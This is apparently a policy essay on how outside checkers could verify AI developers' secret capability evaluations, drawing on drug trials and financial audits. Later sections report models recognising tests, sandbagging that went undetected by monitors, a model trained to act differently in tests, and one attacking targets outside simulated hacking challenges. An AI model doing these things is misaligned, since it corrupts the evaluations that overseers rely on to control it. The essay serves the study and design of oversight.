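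Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the assessment for which it had given METR the deepest access, but nothing from the two reviews it could have vetoed. Evaluators with deeper access see more trade secrets, and a company that shows an evaluator very little has little to redact. The number of redactions is therefore a poor measure of how open a developer is.

A veto is more worrying than a redaction because the public may never learn that a critical review exists. Anthropic reduced this risk in the February case by letting METR say publicly that a review was under way. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) expect different terms for future work, after an Anthropic announcement about independent evaluators.

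The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations that includes METR, published a standard, AEF-1, that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency. Shared conditions make it harder for a developer to get weaker terms by making evaluators compete for its work. But the standard is voluntary, so a developer can still hire an evaluator that doesn't follow it, or not use an outside evaluator at all.

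Developers could also let someone other than their managers commission the check. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors, can request an outside review of the risk reports. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trust had not done so for the August report. If it used this power routinely, its role would be closer to that of the independent directors who hire a public company's auditor.

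### The White House accord

Outside audits may soon become more common. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's preferred term for AI. The two-page document sets out four layers of checks, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

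1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the company's teams and from the auditors.

This closely follows the structure at public companies, including the committee of independent directors that hears the outside auditor's concerns.

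The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the White House published dates agreed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a board committee meeting to review its compliance.

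The companies could therefore hire their auditors a month before they have standards for the auditors to apply. They would also write those standards themselves, unlike companies that have their accounts audited.

The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether controls work. According to the December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". Neither description clearly requires anyone to check an evaluation score. An auditor could confirm that the developer in the running example has a working system for recording crashes without asking how the developer counted the 40 crashed runs.

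These accounts of the accord and the December dates mention no minimum access to models, logs or computing records, and no duty to publish the auditor's findings. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow, confidential review with no end date.

The December statement, as The Jerusalem Post reports it, names no auditors. METR seems an obvious candidate, but it has said in the past that it does not claim to have audited anything. Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels, and an audit at the most basic level would take a few weeks to a few months. An auditor hired on 31 December would therefore struggle to finish even that before the board committees are due to meet.

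The commitments are voluntary. Mascellino reports that Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to the accord's text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. For now, a company that missed a deadline would mainly risk embarrassment, although one that falsely claimed to have met it might be sued for misleading the public.

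Supporters present the accord as a way to earn public trust. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the companies had agreed to several layers of auditing and controls, and stressed that the public needs to be confident the technology works as intended. Basu (2026) was more sceptical in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarising the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

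The accord's supporters reasonably argue that a shared promise to hire auditors is better than occasional invitations. But experience in Gujarat suggests that hiring auditors achieves little when the companies choose them and nobody repeats their work. The contracts will be more informative than the accord, particularly on whether auditors can demand raw logs and publish a critical opinion without the company's approval.

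### Present practice, step by step

The table compares the older fields' methods with the checks of AI developers' internal results described above, as of early December 2026. "Absent" means that none of the AI cases included the step.

| Step | Present practice | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the test in advance | Developers publish some danger thresholds but can change them, and they don't register each planned run | Partly done |
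| Recalculate the result | METR reanalysed Anthropic's benchmark scores and corrected its survey count | Partly done |
| Repeat the developer's secret tests | Evaluators ran their own tasks instead | Absent |
| Run the checker's own tasks | METR and government institutes do this for some models before release | Done for some models |
| Trace results to source records | METR read transcripts of an incident at OpenAI, but did not trace an evaluation score to its logs | Partly done |
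| Choose a sample large enough to catch a material error | No evaluator set a material error for a developer's score and calculated how many logs to read | Absent |
| Search for unreported runs | No evaluator matched computing records with reported results | Absent |
| Make the checker independent | METR takes no fee from developers, but they decide whether to invite it and what it sees | Partly done |
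| Inspect the checker's work | No equivalent of the PCAOB examines evaluators' files | Absent |
| Publish the finding | METR publishes its conclusions and discloses important redactions, but developers can remove evidence and have sometimes held a veto | Partly done |
| Penalise false statements | California can fine developers, but its law may not cover a false score on AI research tasks | Partly done |

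## Where secret AI evaluations differ from trials and accounts

Developers and evaluators skip some of these steps only because nobody requires them. Other steps are harder to copy because an AI model differs from a drug or a set of accounts in ways that limit what a check can prove.

### Inspection can spoil a test

Inspectors can reread a hospital chart without changing what it shows about the patient, but an AI test task loses its value once the model has seen it. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues, 2025) recommends treating a test as leaked as soon as anyone shares it online or sends it to a model. The paper draws on more than a decade of machine learning contests on the website Kaggle.

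A public description of secret test data can give some participants an advantage, even if the data itself stays secret. In a Kaggle contest on predicting earthquakes, a few teams found a research paper that described the hidden test data, with summary statistics and a graph, and used it to their advantage. A checker's public report could cause the same problem if it describes tasks too closely.

Under the strict rule, most suites could be used only once. If an expert needs two days to prepare an engineering task, replacing all 400 tasks in the running example would take 800 working days. Sculley and colleagues accept that their rule makes exact repetition harder. They would rather have a repeatable procedure that keeps producing new tasks than a fixed test that everyone can rerun.

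A checker can usually avoid this problem. The danger comes from copies of a task, so reading it on the developer's own computer doesn't put it into any model's training data. The checker can therefore work on the developer's premises, take away only notes, and ask the developer to retire any task that has to leave the building. Replacing the 76 tasks whose logs the checker read in the specimen opinion would take 152 days, but this would usually be unnecessary.

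Trials have a milder form of the same problem. Once researchers have unblinded a trial, they can't make themselves forget who received the drug, so Amgen had to bring in new specialists to rejudge the Tavneos patients.

### When both sides have secrets

The problem is harder when the evaluator brings its own tasks, because it doesn't want the developer to see them and the developer doesn't want to hand over its model. If the evaluator sends the tasks through the developer's ordinary online service, the developer receives them in readable form. The developer can promise not to store them, but the evaluator can't check that it keeps the promise.

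Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, tested a way around this in a pilot. It relies on a secure enclave, a protected computing environment whose memory even the owner of the machine is not supposed to be able to read. The test has five steps:

1. One side starts the enclave, usually on rented cloud computers.
2. The chip signs a short code computed from the software inside, so both sides can check which programs will handle their secrets.
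3. Each side reviews the other's code. Either may black out parts, as long as software confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions that can't send data out.
4. The developer sends in the model and the evaluator sends in the tasks, both encrypted.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the agreed results and shuts down.

The pilot tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small Google model, running on a single Nvidia H100 chip. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and no model had processed them before. They covered topics such as cyberattacks, self-harm and chemical weapons. Staff at AVERI, an evaluation institute, decrypted the model's answers and judged them. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a second test with its own prompts.

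Trask and colleagues published no scores, so the pilot shows that two organisations can run such a test but not whether doing so changes any result. The pilot also fell short of the full design. AVERI could not inspect the proprietary Google code that the model needed, and outsiders could not rebuild all of the enclave's software to confirm that it matched the published version.

The more serious weakness is that Google's own services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud provider and the chip maker don't work together against them. Here the cloud provider and the developer were the same company, so the evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. Trask and colleagues acknowledge this and plan to revisit it. They also report that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the computing, which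 adds less than 5% overhead. Larger models will need many chips working together, which the pilot did not include.

An enclave would help less with the running example, because the developer wrote the 400 tasks and could already have trained the model on them. The enclave could still prove that a particular model was tested on a particular version of the suite, if it recorded a code for each and the checker could match the model's code to that of the model on sale.

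Other cryptographic tools have similar uses. Pardasani and Singh (2026), in *Who Verifies the Benchmark?*, describe a scheme in which a judge commits to a score before learning which model produced the answer. They also mention proofs that a particular type of model produced an output, which don't reveal the model itself. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose chips that could confirm that a model scored below a limit while keeping the details private. Cryptography can show that a test ran as described, but not that the model performed as well as it could. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues call it "a very difficult open problem" to make such tests robust against a model that someone has trained to underperform.

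### Proving that a model can't do something

A drug company usually wants to show that its drug works, whereas a developer whose model is below a danger threshold wants to show that the model can't do something. A badly run test can easily produce that result.

The FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance written with European and Japanese regulators, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. If a drug beats a placebo, the result proves that the trial could detect a difference, but if it doesn't, either the drug failed or the trial could not detect its effect. Antidepressants known to work often fail to beat a placebo, even in well-run trials.

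A company's incentive to prevent errors also depends on the result it wants. Patients who skip their pills make a good drug look weaker, so a company that wants to show a benefit tries hard to prevent this. In a trial meant to show that two treatments are about equally good, skipped pills can help the company, and the FDA warns that the company may have much less reason to prevent them. Similarly, crashed runs, broken tools and short time limits help an AI developer that wants a low score, even if nobody intended that effect.

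One remedy is to include a treatment with a known effect. To show that a new drug doesn't cause a particular harm, researchers ordinarily give another group a drug that does. When companies test whether a drug disturbs the heart's rhythm, for example, they often give some volunteers moxifloxacin, an antibiotic that slightly lengthens part of the heartbeat. If the trial doesn't detect moxifloxacin's effect, then finding no effect from the new drug is only weak evidence that there is none.

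A secret suite could use three similar controls:

| Drug trial | Secret suite | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier trials of the same design detected drugs that work | People have solved every task under the test conditions | Some tasks turn out to be impossible |
| One group takes a drug that is known to work | Experienced engineers, or a stronger AI system, take the same test | They also score below the danger threshold |
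| Different groups take different doses | The model takes the test with different computing budgets | The score is still rising at the largest budget |

**Solvable tasks.** If 50 of the 400 tasks in the running example were impossible, the model would have solved 184 of the 350 solvable tasks, or 52.6%. Before testing the model, the developer should run a known solution to every task through the scoring program, which would expose many impossible tasks and scoring faults.

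A developer can check whether its test suite detects engineering ability by giving the same tasks to a stronger AI system or to its own experienced engineers. If the engineers pass 90% of the tasks in the time allowed, the suite can evidently detect that ability. If they pass only 48%, the developer's threshold would clear them too, so a model that it clears could be as capable as they are. Human comparisons are expensive, but for the most capable models there may be no stronger AI system to use instead.

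**Stated elicitation effort.** Suppose the model scores 38% with 30 minutes per task, 42% with an hour and 46% with two hours. Each doubling adds four points, so four hours might take it to the threshold. The developer should report all three scores, because the 46% would be much more reassuring if the model had already scored 45% with one hour.

Evaluators need a separate rule for scoring refusals, because a model that declines a dangerous task may still be able to do it. OpenAI counts refusals as successes in some biological tests to get a conservative upper bound on ability, according to a passage quoted in *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*. A safety claim should err toward overestimating ability, but the post suggests that this adjustment may also have produced some of the largest apparent jumps in ability.

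An easy test is better than a hard one for ruling out an ability. *STREAM (ChemBio)* includes a sample report on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, which is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score below the 60% that science undergraduates achieve is therefore strong evidence against a dangerous ability, while a higher score is only weak evidence for it. The developer in the running example has less support for its claim, because a model could fail 54% of a set of hard engineering tasks and still be very useful to researchers.

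All of this assumes that the model is trying to do well. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues formally that when a test measures whether a system can tell things apart, a pass sets a minimum for the system's ability, but a failure sets a maximum only if the system was cooperating. Better controls can't solve this problem, because a model that passes easy tasks could still deliberately underperform on hard ones.

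Neither drug trials nor AI evaluations can prove that a risk is absent. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. Regulators accept this because the sponsor reports how many patients it studied and for how long. An AI developer can make a similarly limited claim, such as "the model scored below 200 with these tools and two hours per task, on a suite where engineers scored 90%".

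### A model that changes within weeks

A tablet should contain the same drug months after its approval, whereas Anthropic published system cards for different AI models about six weeks apart in 2026. The first, on 9 June, covered Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the second, on 24 July, covered Claude Opus 5. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two forms of one underlying model, and Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards in high-risk areas.

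The products built on a model can also change while the model stays the same. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on 3 September, and by the end of the month it had added appendices on two more models and on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra. A test of Astra alone may not show what these agents can do, because extra tools and time can raise a model's score.

Outside testers sometimes can't check the final version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that the British AI Security Institute could not properly test whether OpenAI's final safeguards for GPT-5.5 worked. OpenAI said its own outside testing campaigns had confirmed that the safeguards worked.

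Companies change constantly too, so auditors give an opinion on a particular date and period. Drug makers offer a better example for handling frequent updates. A company that changes how it makes an approved biological drug may not have to repeat the clinical trials if laboratory tests show that the new version is comparable to the old one. If those tests leave doubts, the company runs further studies.

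An AI developer could rerun part of its suite after each update, but this saves less work when the score is close to the threshold. On 100 of the 400 tasks, chance gives a standard deviation of about five percentage points if the attempts are independent, so a model with a true rate of 46% would often score between 41% and 51%. The short test could confirm that a model far below the threshold had not crossed it, but the developer in the running example, whose score is close to the threshold, would need to repeat the whole suite.

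### A model that recognises the test

Unlike blood samples, AI models can recognise tests, and they are getting better at it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could distinguish tests from real use, using 746 records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

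This measures whether models can tell a test from real use when asked, not whether they consider the question during a test or change their behaviour. Li and colleagues also had to assume that the models answered honestly. The choice of records also affected the results, because every model that judged text written by Claude models tended to rate it as more like real use. The 12 models did not include the most capable ones of late 2026.

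Outside testers have also found signs that models recognise tests. Apollo Research, which looks for deception by AI systems, had three days to test a near-final version of GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at one high setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions another case, in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the test.

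When a model recognises that it is being tested, its bad behaviour can also be harder to interpret. In simulated hacking challenges, the British institute found that Astra sometimes attacked targets outside the challenge. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the setting was simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this affected its behaviour. A model that attacks only when it correctly believes the setting is simulated is less worrying than one that would attack even if it believed the setting was real.

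For a test of engineering ability, the main concern is that a model will sandbag, or deliberately do worse than it can. OpenAI found that Astra could sandbag without being caught, even by monitors designed to detect it. But OpenAI had instructed it to sandbag, so the finding doesn't show that Astra tends to do so without instruction.

There is also evidence that recognising a test often has little effect on a model's behaviour. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more than earlier models did, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements about being tested had little effect on what they did. It therefore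 seems wrong to discard every result from a model that mentions a test, but the developer should show that recognising the test did not change the result.

One way to check whether recognising a test affects a model's results is to compare runs with and without signs that it did so. OpenAI did this when it replayed about 54,000 of its staff's coding tasks with Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra had 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour than Sol. The reduction was about 57% when OpenAI counted only tasks where neither model's reasoning mentioned a test, so stated recognition did not explain the improvement.

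The same comparison could undermine the claim in the running example. Suppose the model mentions a test in 100 of its 400 runs and succeeds in only 30 of them. It would have succeeded in 154 of the other 300, or 51.3%, which is above the danger line. However, the 100 tasks may be harder. If an older model that rarely mentions tests also does much worse on those tasks, their difficulty is the more likely explanation.

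This comparison misses a model that recognises a test without mentioning it. Hua and colleagues (2025) trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity during tests so that it behaved as it did with real users. A checker could make the same kind of adjustment while running a secret suite and see whether the score rises, but would need access to the model's internals.

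Companies also behave differently when they know a check is coming. At the end of a quarter in 2008, the investment bank Lehman Brothers temporarily moved about $50 billion off its balance sheet. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and turned up the pollution controls. Outsiders discovered this after measuring emissions on the road. Those checking AI evaluations can likewise compare test results with performance in ordinary use. If a model completes 46% of test tasks but 70% of similar work for the developer's own engineers, the developer would need to explain the gap.

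### No agreed measure

Accounting rules define profit in enough detail for two auditors to argue about the same number, but AI developers have no such rules for a model's ability to do AI research. Even one company's scores may not be comparable over time. OpenAI warns that readers generally shouldn't compare its latest safety results directly with those in earlier system cards. Anthropic keeps its own version of a public index of AI ability, and it had to revise its system card for Claude Mythos Preview the day after publication to distinguish its version from the public one.

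Small differences in a test can change which model looks better. Cruz and Aji describe a popular set of school mathematics problems on which Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors. After other researchers removed faulty problems, Llama made eight times as many errors as Claude. Engineering test suites probably contain similar faults that are harder to find.

Success on short tasks may be weak evidence that a model can develop a new AI model, which takes months and involves choosing what to try, sharing scarce computers and noticing when a result is wrong. Short tasks can overstate a model's ability. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time would complete a project of 20 consecutive steps only about 12% of the time, unless it can find and fix its mistakes.

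A moderate score can also understate the danger. Suppose the 400 tasks are a fair sample of the engineers' work and all take equally long. If the model instantly did the 46% it can solve, and the staff always knew which solutions were right, the same staff could do 1 ÷ (1 − 0.46), or about 1.85, times as much work. At the 50% danger threshold, they could do twice as much. The real gain would be smaller because people have to check the solutions, but the calculation suggests that crossing the threshold makes very little difference.

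Medicine has made serious mistakes with measures that seemed reasonable. Doctors once gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with these heartbeats were more likely to die. Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed irregular heartbeats but increased deaths. In a large trial, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo. The irregular heartbeats were a surrogate endpoint, a measure that stands in for what patients care about.

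Accountants also disagree about values when an asset has no market price. In 2007 PwC audited both the investment bank Goldman Sachs and the insurer AIG. Goldman demanded $1.8 billion in collateral from AIG that year because it thought mortgage securities insured by AIG had lost value. AIG disagreed and at first paid $450 million.

These fields have ways to test their imperfect measures. Researchers trust blood pressure as a surrogate because many trials have shown that drugs that lower it also prevent strokes. A developer could gather similar evidence by recording each model's score on the suite and measuring how much the model sped up real research. If a rise in score from 30% to 46% came with a large gain in research output, the developer would have some basis for a threshold. But a few models a year would provide only a handful of data points, and other improvements would make the comparison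 less clear.

Until that evidence exists, a checker should judge the score separately from what it means. The claim that the model solved fewer than 200 tasks can be well supported while the claim that it can't dangerously speed up AI research remains little more than an informed opinion.

### No gate before internal use

A company can't sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it. Listed companies must file audited accounts, and the SEC does not normally accept them if the auditor disclaims an opinion. Under these rules, the company bears the consequences of missing evidence. An AI evaluator who disclaims an opinion may embarrass the developer, but the developer can usually release the model anyway.

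Transformer objects that the public had only OpenAI's word that GPT-5.5's final safeguards worked. Under drug law, an unanswered question that important could have delayed approval.

Even a check before public release may come too late for a model that speeds up AI research, because the developer's own staff can use it to build its successor months before customers see it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment tests that can block a model before its staff use it. After testing, Astra went through a period of restricted use inside the company. These tests come at the right stage of development, but OpenAI runs them and decides whether the model passes. The White House accord adds outside auditors but does not require them to finish their work before anyone uses a model.

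Drug regulation and financial audit have gaps too. Auditors examine a year's accounts after the company has spent the money, and many private American companies need no audit. Doctors can prescribe an approved drug for conditions the FDA never assessed it for.

Drug law does, however, require a review at the earlier stage. Before a sponsor first gives a new drug to people in the United States, it generally has to send the FDA its plans and safety data and wait 30 days, during which the agency can stop the trial. The sponsor has to show that there is enough evidence to begin testing the drug on people, but not that the drug works.

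A similar rule for AI could require a developer to give an outside checker its registered plan, scores and logs before using a new model widely in its own research. A 30-day wait would be a long delay for a company that releases a model every six weeks, and it could also hold up safety work. The wait could be five working days for a model far below its danger thresholds and longer for one as close to them as the model in the running example.

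The rule would also have to define internal use, because staff need to work with a model to test it, and a developer could describe months of ordinary research as testing. A limit on computing time would be easier to enforce. The developer could use the model freely up to a fixed number of machine-hours, and the checker could compare the company's computing records with that limit.
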